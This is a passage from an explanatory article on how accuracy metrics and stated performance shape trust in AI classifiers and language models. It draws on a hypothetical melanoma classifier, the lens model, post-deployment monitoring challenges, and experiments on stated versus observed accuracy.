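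The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and 26 customer service tasks are too few for precise comparisons. Its results support repeating a test more than they support choosing one model over another. How much consistency matters depends on the job. A programmer who reviews every suggestion may be happy with an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, but the same agent could do real damage if it issued refunds without supervision.

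### Equal accuracy, different errors

The vendor's classifier missed 10 more melanomas than its equally accurate rival and raised 10 fewer false alarms, so the two gave different answers for at least 20 of the 200 test photographs, and possibly as many as 40. A clinic that replaced one with the other would see no change in test accuracy but would get different answers for at least one in ten photographs like these.

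*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found much larger differences between language models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16–66% of questions. Among models above 60% accuracy, the range was 16–38%. Yang and Wang attribute this to systematic differences between models, because the evaluators used fixed prompts and settings meant to remove randomness. Some of the difference may still be variation between runs, since the agents in the Princeton study varied under similar settings.

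The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. If each is 95% accurate, they can differ on at most 10% of questions. But even a small number of errors can distort research if they fall mostly on one group.

Yang and Wang show this with a simulated drug study, in which a program reads patients' records and notes who had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on their statistical scale. A program that is 85% accurate and makes its errors at random gives an estimate of 0.62. A program that is 93.6% accurate but misses mostly reactions among patients who took the drug gives 0.37, which makes the drug look safer than it is. A program that is 93.8% accurate but misses mostly reactions among the other patients gives 1.43. The last two programs are almost equally accurate, but one estimate is too low and the other too high, and both are further from the true effect than the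 estimate from the 85% accurate program.

They then repeated two published studies, using eight language models in place of the original human markers. One study was a trial of a literacy programme, in which human markers' scores for children's essays gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. All eight sets of scores indicated that the programme helped, but the largest estimate was 84% higher than the smallest. The model whose scores were closest to the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

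The other study, which used paid online workers, found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad news. Two of the eight models produced the opposite result. This does not prove that those two models were wrong, because the workers may have made mistakes too. But a researcher who had used only one of the eight would not have known that her conclusion depended on which model she chose. Yang and Wang recommend that researchers repeat their main analysis with several models and have people check a sample of the labels.

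### Monitoring after deployment

Since testing can't cover every later change, organisations may also monitor a system while people use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe what makes monitoring difficult. The report collects experts' views and does not test any monitoring method. It mainly covers generative AI, but several of the problems would also arise at the clinic.

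The most basic problem with monitoring a model in use is that the correct answers are often missing or late. If the doctors biopsy all 180 lesions the classifier flags, they will soon know how many were melanomas and can calculate its precision. They will not biopsy the 1,820 lesions it cleared. Some of the 15 missed melanomas may be discovered only when patients return with more advanced cancer, so the doctors may not know the classifier's recall for years. They could ask a specialist to re-examine a random 200 of the cleared lesions, but on average that sample would contain fewer than two missed melanomas, too few for a useful estimate.

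Doctors can count alarms without knowing any diagnoses, but a change in the count is hard to interpret. Suppose the number rises from 180 a year to 260. Melanoma may have become twice as common, in which case 170 of the alarms are right and precision has risen to 65%. Or a new camera may have raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 9.2%, in which case only 85 are right and precision has fallen to 33%. The rise can prompt an investigation, but the doctors need diagnoses to find out which has happened.

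They would also need to decide in advance how large a change should prompt an investigation. Workshop participants said that agreed baselines and thresholds for this are lacking, as are standards for monitoring in general. Some changes emerge only over long periods, and keeping detailed records for that long costs money and can threaten users' privacy.

Monitoring what people do with a system's answers is harder still. Participants warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so the replies may not be representative. Records of conversations also leave out what happens afterwards. A company with only the chat logs from the Oxford trial would have seen that a relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations, but not that only about a third of users went on to name one.

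## How a metric becomes a cue for trust

The clinic's doctors can't see how accurate the classifier is on their patients, so they have to infer it from things they can see, such as the 90% in the brochure, the look of the app or a colleague's opinion. Schlicker and colleagues describe this process in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model and compare it to judging a stranger's personality. Someone who meets a talkative man in colourful clothes may conclude that he is extraverted, although extraversion itself can't be seen. In the same way, a metric is a visible cue to a classifier's hidden accuracy.

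### Four ways to misjudge a classifier

In the model, a judgment is accurate only if the cue is relevant and available, and the person detects it and uses it correctly. These four conditions come from the psychologist David Funder's work on personality. The clinic's 90% could fail to meet any of them.

A cue is relevant if better systems tend to have better values of it. If every vendor chose its own test photographs, a mediocre classifier might score 95% on easy ones and a good classifier 85% on hard ones. The vendor's 90% would then be true but almost useless for predicting which classifier would do best at the clinic.

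A relevant figure may still be unavailable to the person using the model. The clinic's manager might read the brochure before buying the classifier, while the app itself displays no scores. A doctor who joined the clinic a year later would have no way to learn the figure and might judge the classifier by the app's appearance.

If the vendor then added the 90% to the app behind a faint link at the bottom of the settings page, the figure would be available, but a doctor with a full waiting room would probably never detect it. Schlicker and colleagues mention time pressure, limited attention and poor screen contrast as possible reasons why people miss a cue.

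Finally, a doctor who finds the figure can misuse it, for instance by mistaking it for the chance that a flagged patient has melanoma.

These failures need different remedies. A clear explanation would help the doctor who misreads the figure, but not the one who never sees it, and it would not fix badly chosen photographs. Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish a justified judgment from an accurate one. A doctor may find the figure, read it correctly and still expect too much because the vendor tested the classifier on patients very different from hers. The cues she had justify her judgment, so the remedy is to give her better cues rather than to blame her.

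The model is a theory, and Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test. People often do not know which cues they used or what standard they applied.

### The lens model

The idea behind the four conditions comes from another psychologist, Egon Brunswik, who pictured cues as a lens through which people judge what they can't observe. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who has to guess the heights of skyscrapers. She can't measure them, but she can count floors or compare a building with its neighbours.

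Hammond, Hursch and Todd, and also Tucker, turned this idea into what *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* calls the lens model equation. To use it, a researcher collects a person's judgments of many cases and finds out the true values. She then fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. One predicts the true values and the other predicts the person's judgments. The correlation between the judgments and the true values is

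$$r_a = R_e R_i\,G + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;\sqrt{1-R_i^2}\;C$$

$R_e$ is the correlation between the true values and one formula's predictions of them, so it measures how well the cues predict the true values. $R_i$ is the correlation between the person's judgments and a second formula's predictions of those judgments, so it measures how consistently she uses the cues. $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it is high when she gives each cue about the right relative weight. $C$ is the correlation between the two formulas' prediction errors.

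Suppose a buyer compares many classifiers and sees only their test scores. The scores correlate 0.5 with performance at her clinic, and her judgments correlate 0.9 with the scores. Because there is only one cue, $G$ is 1 as long as she treats higher scores as better. If whatever else affects her judgments has nothing to do with performance, $C$ is 0, and

$$r_a = 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.45$$

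Even if she learned to follow the scores perfectly, her judgments would correlate only 0.5 with performance, because the scores themselves correlate only 0.5 with it. If vendors improved their tests until the scores correlated 0.8 with performance, her judgments would correlate 0.72 with it, even if she read the scores no more carefully than she does now.

An irrelevant cue can make her judgments worse. Suppose she also sees each classifier's app, and the app's attractiveness is uncorrelated with both the classifier's performance and its score. If her judgments now correlate 0.72 with attractiveness and 0.54 with the scores, $R_i$ is still 0.9, because the two cues together predict her judgments as well as the scores did before. But $G$ falls to 0.6, and $r_a$ falls to 0.27.

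$C$ is usually small. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of 0.08, which would raise the first buyer's 0.45 only to 0.48. But she could also try each classifier on her own patients and learn things the scores leave out. If that raised $C$ to 0.5 and nothing else changed, she would reach 0.64, which is higher than she would get by following the scores perfectly.

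Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. We can't tell from this result alone whether the slides contained too little information or the pathologists used it badly. The equation can distinguish these explanations, because uninformative slides would lower $R_e$ and badly weighted features would lower $G$.

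A high correlation is not enough for well-calibrated trust, however. A buyer who overestimated every classifier's accuracy by 20 points could still rank them all correctly. Scholten and colleagues object that the equation gives each person fixed weights, although people learn from experience. They cite evidence that newcomers to a task at first follow the most noticeable cues instead of the most accurate ones. A large "90%" on the cover of a brochure may therefore most influence the buyers who know least about classifiers.

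### From the engineers to the doctor

A score usually reaches a doctor through other people. Schlicker and colleagues call information that comes directly from a system a primary cue, and information from someone else's assessment a secondary cue. The vendor's engineers ran the test, so they have primary cues, including accuracy, precision, recall and every error. If they give a certification body only the accuracy, the body can't judge the recall without running its own test. It may then issue a label, which may persuade a hospital manager to buy the classifier, and the manager's enthusiasm may persuade the doctors.

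Suppose a competing classifier scored 89% on the same 200 photographs. The table shows the vendor's score in a launch table (the comparison a developer publishes with a new product), in a model card (a document describing a model's purpose, data and limitations), and at several later stages.

| Where the score goes | What the reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Launch table | 90%, next to the competitor's 89% | 15 of the 20 errors were missed cancers, and the lead is only two photographs |
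| Model card | 90%, with the intended use, the data and known biases | Anything the developer didn't measure or chose to omit |
| Leaderboard | First place | The size of the lead and the kind of patients in the test |
| News story | "The most accurate skin cancer AI" | The name of the test and the products it covered |
| Buyer's email to staff | "We have bought the best one" | Any score at all |
| Doctor's screen | "Melanoma" | How likely this particular answer is to be right |

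A model card can restore details that a launch table leaves out, but only for readers who open and understand it. News stories can also omit essential details. The coverage of GPT-6 Astra, for example, left out the harnesses. Not every score passes through all these stages in this order.

Information can disappear for several reasons. Schlicker and colleagues cite Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data as a deliberately false cue, but a coworker may give an honest but uninformed opinion. A developer may report a single figure to save the reader time, or withhold details to protect trade secrets or privacy. If a vendor doesn't report recall, that is therefore a reason to ask for the figure, but weak evidence that the vendor is hiding something.

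Secondary cues also reflect the standards of whoever produced them. The manager may call the classifier "the best one" because it is accurate enough and saves money, while the doctor cares most about missed cancers. If she assumes he shares her standards, she may trust the classifier too much, even though it does meet his. Labels have the same problem. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that a "trustworthy AI" label come with a summary of the standards behind it. They also suggest that some metrics could carry an expiry date. The clinic's 90% figure, for example, might expire when the staff replace the camera.

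Secondary cues are still often worth using, because most people lack the expertise to evaluate a system's documentation. A doctor with ten free minutes may learn more from a competent auditor's verdict than from the test report, though she then has to judge the auditor as well as the classifier.

### Shortcuts that a score invites

A doctor who processed the 90% systematically would ask which photographs the vendor used and how many, which errors the classifier made, and how common melanoma is among her own patients. If she lacks the time or statistical knowledge, she will probably use a heuristic instead. Liao and Sundar describe several heuristics that a score or its source could trigger.

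A metric can become a cue for trust because some people treat a numerical explanation as a sign that an algorithm is intelligent, whatever the numbers mean. "90%" could persuade them just by looking mathematical, and a vendor can easily print a number. Liao and Sundar see no reason to expect this reaction to be prominent in the hypothetical doctor and patient who use their diagnosis app, so it is a possibility to test rather than a general fact about users.

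People also defer to authorities, such as a body that has certified the system, and to companies with good reputations. They tend to follow the opinions of many others too, which may partly explain the appeal of a leaderboard based on thousands of votes.

Designers can also teach people a shortcut. Liao and Sundar suggest explaining, with evidence, that a metric above a certain threshold is acceptable. This would save the doctors time, but it could mislead them if the designers chose the wrong metric. At the clinic, a program that called every lesion harmless would pass a rule that accepted any accuracy above 90%, but it would fail any minimum standard for recall.

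Liao and Sundar call a heuristic unfounded if there is little evidence for it or it is unlikely to hold in the situation, but they don't regard heuristics as errors in themselves. Trusting a certificate is reasonable if the certifier tested the classifier on patients like the clinic's, but not if it checked only how the vendor stores photographs. Liao and Sundar also advise designers to present performance information when someone starts using a system, because people tend to anchor on what they learn first.

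They judge that certification and doctors' ratings are more likely than metrics to give the patient in their example well-calibrated trust. This is plausible for the ratings, since a doctor can assess a diagnosis that the patient cannot. It is less convincing for the certificate, because a patient who defers to it as an authority may not notice that it comes from the review board of the company selling the app.

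### Researchers who doubt leaderboards

People with technical training use shortcuts too. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. The researchers generally trusted peers most, then independent evaluators, then vendors.

Seven also knew that developers can tailor models to fixed benchmarks, but some still used leaderboards to shortlist models before testing them themselves. One participant described a ranking as a "prior", a starting assumption that later evidence can overturn.

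Sadeghi and colleagues write that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but continued to use them, which they call a paradox. This claim seems too strong given their own counts, because they identified this kind of scepticism in six interviews and the use of leaderboards as a filter in only three. Five participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so they are unlikely to have relied on them.

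It isn't clearly a paradox either. In the lens model, a score that correlates 0.5 with performance is still useful, and someone who uses it only to shorten a list gives it limited weight. Researchers may also have reasons to use a ranking they don't believe. All three participants who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the highest-scoring models.

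Relying on peers doesn't necessarily avoid the faults of leaderboards. A colleague may recommend a model because it ranked first on a leaderboard, without mentioning the ranking. A researcher who then checks the leaderboard may think that two independent cues agree.

All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena, to those based on fixed benchmarks. Some found votes easier to interpret. One did not understand what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would mean. But the interviewer showed participants examples of both kinds, so some of the preferences may have been first impressions. A cue that is easy to understand can also be unreliable, and five participants said people might be able to manipulate the votes.

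The participants wanted information that rankings leave out. Five asked for scores on specific tasks, and some asked for confidence intervals. Seven wanted to know what each model costs, which matters to a buyer but is not evidence of performance.

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight people, which is enough to learn how some people think but not how common their views are. Five were PhD students, and the team recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. One researcher, who regularly used leaderboards himself, conducted and coded all the interviews. The participants described their own habits, and nobody observed them choosing a model.

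### An assistant with one function or three

An experiment can show whether a cue changes people's judgments. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users in the United States the same post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. For about half of them, chosen at random, the assistant only summarised the post. For the others, it also labelled the post's topics and checked its facts. About half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its answers.

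Ninety percent of participants correctly reported whether the assistant had one function or more than one. Those who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, with a standardised effect of 0.40, which can be read much like a correlation. The effect on how intelligent it seemed was only 0.13, and was no longer statistically significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests. They found no reliable effect on trust in the assistant's ability, integrity or benevolence. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of these judgments, although 75% of the people who received it noticed it.

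In the terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the extra functions were available and most people detected them, but people did not treat them as strong evidence of ability. That may have been sensible, because an assistant that does three things does not necessarily do any of them well.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about the clinic's 90%, because participants saw no performance metric. An accuracy figure claims how well an assistant works, while a list of functions only describes what it does. Experiments on stated accuracy test such claims directly. The participants also saw only one post, had little chance to test the assistant, and did not have to rely on it for anything important. The version with three functions contained more text, which could have affected their ratings. The results also do not rule out a small effect on trust, since the estimate for trust in ability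 was 0.11 and Mao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect larger effects.

The experiment also shows a risk in relying on surveys to choose cues. Participants who thought the assistant was versatile also tended to think it was intelligent, and the link between the two ratings was 0.60. A company that looked only at this link might expect extra functions to make its assistant seem much more intelligent. When Mao and colleagues added the functions, the estimated effect on perceived intelligence was about a fifth as large.

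## Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and trust in experiments

A doctor at the clinic starts with the classifier's stated accuracy, the 90% in the brochure. Once she has used it on patients and later learned their diagnoses, she also has its observed accuracy, the share of those cases it got right. Experimenters can measure how much stated accuracy affects trust by showing different people the same predictions and varying only the stated figure.

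### The speed-dating experiments

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates. Each description gave basic facts about both people, what one of them wanted in a partner and how that person had rated the other. Participants guessed whether that person would want a second date, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

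In the first experiment, 1,994 participants were told either nothing about the model's accuracy or that it had been right about 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. All four statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on a test set of 500 people. They used 40 dates for which all four models made the same predictions. After 20 dates, each participant saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

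Yin and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the model, and also calculated two measures from their answers:

$$\text{agreement fraction}=\frac{\text{final answers that match the model's}}{\text{all answers}}$$

$$\text{switch fraction}=\frac{\text{answers changed to match the model's}}{\text{first answers that differed from the model's}}$$

Suppose a participant's first answers match the model's on 12 of 20 dates, and she switches to the model's answer on 2 of the other 8. Her agreement fraction is 14/20, or 70%, but her switch fraction is only 2/8, or 25%. The switch fraction is better evidence of trust because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out, agreeing with the model from the start is not a clear sign of relying on it.

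Participants followed the same predictions more often when the stated accuracy was higher. The table gives η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between participants explained by stated accuracy.

| Measure of trust | η² before feedback | η² after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Even before feedback, stated accuracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in switching, so people who read the same figure still behaved very differently. Switching differed mainly between participants who read 90% or 95% and those who read 60%, 70% or no figure. After feedback, the effect on switching was less than a quarter as large, and most of the remaining differences were between 60% and the two highest figures. Some participants could earn a bonus of up to $4 for right answers, on top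 of $1.50 for taking part, but the bonus had no detectable effect on trust.

The third experiment tested observed accuracy. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then learned that it had been right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions. Participants followed them more often if the model had done better in the first half, regardless of its stated accuracy.

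### Two results for a model that was right 55% of the time

The second experiment, with 757 participants, tested whether a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% still mattered after participants saw the model do very well or very poorly. When the model had been right about all of the first 20 dates, participants who had read 90% continued to follow it more than those who had read 60%. When it had been right about 55% of them, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, however, stated accuracy still mattered after participants had observed an accuracy of 55%.

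Yin and colleagues suspect the reason is the gap between the stated accuracies, which was 30 points in the second experiment and 40 in the third. Sample size does not explain it, because the third experiment had slightly fewer people in each group (about 175, compared with 190). Another possible factor is that the lower stated accuracy in the third experiment was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Some participants may have treated such a model as useless rather than slightly worse than a 60% one.

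The experiments also differed in the model's accuracy during the second half, which stayed at 55% in the second experiment but was 80% in the third. Participants received no feedback on individual predictions, but they may have found the more accurate predictions more plausible and so been more willing to follow a model with a good stated accuracy.

The two results are therefore compatible. The second experiment may have failed to detect a small difference, so its non-significant result does not show that people ignore stated accuracy after seeing a model do badly. A later experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin supports the weaker conclusion that people then pay less attention to stated accuracy.

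### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, participants in every group agreed with the model more after feedback, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. This is surprising if people mainly check whether a model reaches its stated accuracy. It also contrasts with earlier experiments by Dzindolet, Dietvorst and their colleagues, which found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it did better than humans.

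Yin and colleagues suggest that participants compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten the model in the first half, so the feedback screen gave almost everyone evidence that the model was better at the task. The screen also showed only totals, so nobody saw which predictions were wrong. In the second experiment, the one exception was participants who had read a stated accuracy of 90% and then saw an observed accuracy of 55%. They did not trust the model more, even if their own score was below 55%. The large gap between the two figures may have made them suspicious.

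This explanation is tentative because the researchers looked for it after collecting the data, and some of the groups they compared had as few as 14 people. Everyone in the first experiment received feedback, so part of the increase could have come from practice or tiredness. The evidence for the effect of observed accuracy itself is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random in the third experiment.

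If the explanation is right, designers could help people by asking them to try a task before seeing the model's answers, as Yin and colleagues recommend. A doctor who had diagnosed 50 photographs herself and learned her score could compare it with the brochure's 90%.

People can also judge a model without a feedback screen if they think they know the right answers. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), participants decided whether 15 tweets were offensive and then saw the same tweets with a classifier's labels. The classifiers were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and participants trusted the more accurate ones more. Accuracy affected trust more than whether the system explained its labels by highlighting words. With the 97% accurate classifier, adding any explanation reduced trust.

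A person who judges a model this way is measuring how often it agrees with her. That works for offensive tweets, which most people can recognise, but it could mislead a doctor. If the doctor wrongly believes that a melanoma is harmless, she will count the classifier's correct diagnosis as a mistake.

### When a stated accuracy of 50% raises trust

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) gave participants a harder task: deciding which hotel reviews were genuine and which had been invented for pay. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers' model was 87% accurate.

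Participants who saw the model's predictions without an accuracy figure were right 61.9% of the time. Those who were also told that it was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time, because they followed it more often. Lai and Tan then told other groups, falsely, that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Trust fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. Even people told that the model was 50% accurate followed it significantly more than those given no figure, although a model that is right half the time is useless for this task.

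One explanation is that participants took the presence of a number as a sign of quality, as the people described earlier took numerical explanations as a sign of intelligence. Similarly, Lai and Tan found that highlighting words at random made people follow the model's predictions more, though not as much as highlighting the words that influenced those predictions.

The effect disappeared when the researchers explained that 50% meant the model was right 5 times out of 10. Participants who read this explanation followed the model about 10% less than those who read only the percentage, and about as much as those who read no accuracy statement. The wording may also explain why Yin and colleagues found no similar boost from a stated accuracy of 60%. They told participants that the model's predictions "were correct on" that percentage of the people in the data set, which already made the number's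 meaning clear. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is uncertain, but a vendor could easily test both wordings on doctors before printing a brochure.

### Adding the model's confidence

Many models also give each answer a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The classifier can have a stated accuracy of 90% across all its answers and a confidence of 60% in its answer for one lesion. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%), the observed accuracy (55% or 95%) and the confidence scores (all low, from 0.5 to 0.8, or all high, from 0.8 to 1).

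The table gives the effects after feedback as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. "Belief" is how likely participants thought each prediction was to be correct.

| Measure | High rather than low confidence | Stated 90% rather than 60% | Observed 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
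| Agreement fraction | No reliable effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | No reliable effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No reliable effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on whether participants switched, though it was based on only 20 dates. Stated accuracy affected switching more when observed accuracy was 95% than when it was 55%, as in the second experiment by Yin and colleagues.

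Participants rated a prediction as more likely to be right when the model's confidence was high, but they were no more likely to follow it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that participants used the confidence score as a starting point when asked how likely the prediction was to be right. The design may also be partly responsible, because each participant saw either only high scores or only low ones and so could not compare high-confidence predictions with low-confidence ones. A doctor would need that comparison to use confidence scores to decide which lesions to examine again.

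In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) let participants make this comparison. They asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. One group had no AI, and the other four saw suggestions from a model that was 80% accurate, with different information for each group. Participants learned whether they were right after every decision.

| What participants saw | Average score |
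|---|---|
| No AI suggestions | 78.0% |
| Suggestions only | 79.0% |
| Suggestions and a statement that they are correct 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Suggestions and a confidence score for each | 82.5% |
| Suggestions, the overall accuracy and the accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The statement about accuracy made participants follow the model more than the suggestions alone did, but it barely changed their scores. In Lai and Tan's experiment, stating the model's accuracy improved people's decisions because the model was far better than they were. Here, people were almost as accurate as the model without help, so following it more helped them little.

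Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Information about individual cases helped these participants decide when to follow the model, but it also misled them. Behzad and colleagues chose the test cases so that the model made half of its mistakes with high confidence. Both groups followed those mistakes more often than people who saw only the suggestions, and followed the low-confidence mistakes less often.

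Not every experiment finds a benefit from such information. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 24.6% of problems correctly on their own and 53.5% to 60.5% with AI predictions. Adding probabilities, heatmaps or explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations written by a language model, but they also agreed with only 75.8% of its correct answers, compared with 84.2%.

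A higher switch or agreement fraction therefore does not prove that people made better decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. If they override it only when it is wrong, all their decisions will be right, but if they override it only when it is right, just a third will be.

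These experiments all described performance with a single accuracy figure or a probability, so they provide little evidence about how people react to precision and recall. Yin and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Kay and colleagues about four hypothetical applications, such as electricity monitoring. Respondents generally gave more weight to recall than to precision when judging whether a classifier was acceptable, but the balance depended on the application. Two classifiers with the same stated accuracy could therefore seem very different to the same user.

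### Language models that were better or worse than advertised

People who use a language model to write or design something often have no answer key, so they can't easily calculate its observed accuracy. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a model corrects the impression left by a misleading introduction to it. The researchers randomly assigned 162 Americans to six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, some based on the model's position on LMArena's leaderboards. The page described the assigned model for a third of participants, a better model for another third and a worse one for the rest.

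Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Before they started, those who had read about a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a worse one. After the three tasks, the first group's ratings had fallen and the second group's had risen, but a gap remained.

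The introduction had no significant effect on the quality of what people produced, but more capable models led to better work. In the speed-dating task, people change their answers when they trust a model more, so trust directly affects how many they get right. Morabito and colleagues point out that a language model writes much of the final product, so a user's opinion of the model may have less influence on the result.

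They also examined which participants changed their ratings most. The coefficients below are standardised, so they can be read like correlations.

| | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Increase in confidence at working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

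Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". The results support a large role for expectations, but their paper's title goes too far. Ratings moved towards the models' true abilities, so people were judging how the models performed as well as what they had been told about them. Whether a model meets someone's expectations also depends on how well it works.

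The quality scores were also noisy, which would weaken any link between quality and ratings. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.30 with those of human raters. The raters agreed with one another no better, and for work made with the GPT models the correlation was 0.18.

The experiment could not understate the accuracy of the worst models or overstate that of the best, so people who read inflated descriptions used weaker models on average. Their ratings still stayed higher, which makes the lasting gap more impressive. However, the experiment lasted only one session, and a month of daily use might close the gap.

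Morabito and colleagues apply their conclusion to leaderboards based on users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena. But Arena voters judge anonymous models, so a model's reputation can't affect their votes unless they recognise the model's style. The concern is more serious for satisfaction surveys and recommendations from colleagues, because survey respondents and colleagues usually know which model they used and what its developer claimed about it.

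### How much weight 20 cases deserve

Suppose a doctor reads that the classifier was right about 450 of 500 test cases, or 90%, and then sees it get 16 of her own 20 cases right. These are the same sizes as the test set and the first half of the speed-dating task. Her observed accuracy is 80%, but it is also an estimate from a sample:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{20}}\approx 0.089$$

The standard error is about 9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. A classifier that is truly 90% accurate would get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time. The doctor therefore has little reason to think the brochure is wrong.

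If both sets of cases come from the same population, she should pool them:

$$\frac{450+16}{500+20}=\frac{466}{520}\approx 89.6\%$$

Her 20 cases lower the estimate by less than half a point. If the brochure had listed 60%, the same 20 cases would have raised her estimate only to 60.8%. By this standard, participants in the first speed-dating experiment reacted far too strongly to feedback. Their estimates for a stated 90% and a stated 60% should have remained almost 30 points apart, but most of the effect of the stated figure disappeared.

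Pooling is correct only if the two samples do come from the same population. The doctor's patients may have earlier melanomas or darker skin than the vendor's, in which case 500 test cases could say less about them than 20 of her own. A simple compromise is to count each test case as a fraction $w$ of a local one:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{450w+16}{500w+20}$$

| Weight of a test case ($w$) | Estimated accuracy |
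|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% |
| 0.1 | 87.1% |
| 0.02 | 83.3% |
| 0 | 80.0% |

The doctor has to choose $w$ by judging how similar the vendor's cases are to hers, so she needs to know how the vendor tested the classifier. Her own results can also help. If the classifier got only 11 of 20 cases right, pooling would still give 88.7%, but a classifier that is 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer right only about 6 times in 100,000. She should conclude that the brochure's figure doesn't apply to her patients and give it very little weight. Participants who largely disregarded a stated accuracy of 90% after observing 55% acted sensibly.

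Participants in the first experiment also had some excuse. They read that the test set was "large" but not that it had 500 people, and nobody told them whether the 40 dates were typical of it. Anyone who ignored the stated accuracy and relied entirely on the feedback would have had exactly the right figure for the second half, but only because the researchers had picked the dates so that the model would be correct on 80% of them. Rechkemmer and Yin still consider it potentially irrational to rely so heavily on a few cases, and think laypeople may need help understanding the uncertainty in an accuracy figure based on so few.

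An accurate estimate doesn't settle whether to follow a particular answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the human's answer and the AI's according to which has the higher expected score, given the available information. For questions with two possible answers, a simple equation applies whenever the two disagree:

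$$P(\text{only the model is right})-P(\text{only the person is right})=a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{person}}$$

Here $a$ is each one's accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 speed dates, the model is right on 80 and a participant is right on 63, and they disagree on 43. The model must be right on 30 of those and the participant on 13. Unless she can tell which 13 they are, she should switch to the model's answer every time, whether its accuracy is 80% or 95%. A switch fraction that rises gradually with stated accuracy is therefore a sign that people respond to the number, but not in the way this ideal decision-maker would.

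When the classifier flags a lesion that looks harmless to a more accurate doctor, she may still be right to order a biopsy, because an unnecessary biopsy does much less harm than a missed melanoma.

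## What calibrated trust should match and how it is measured

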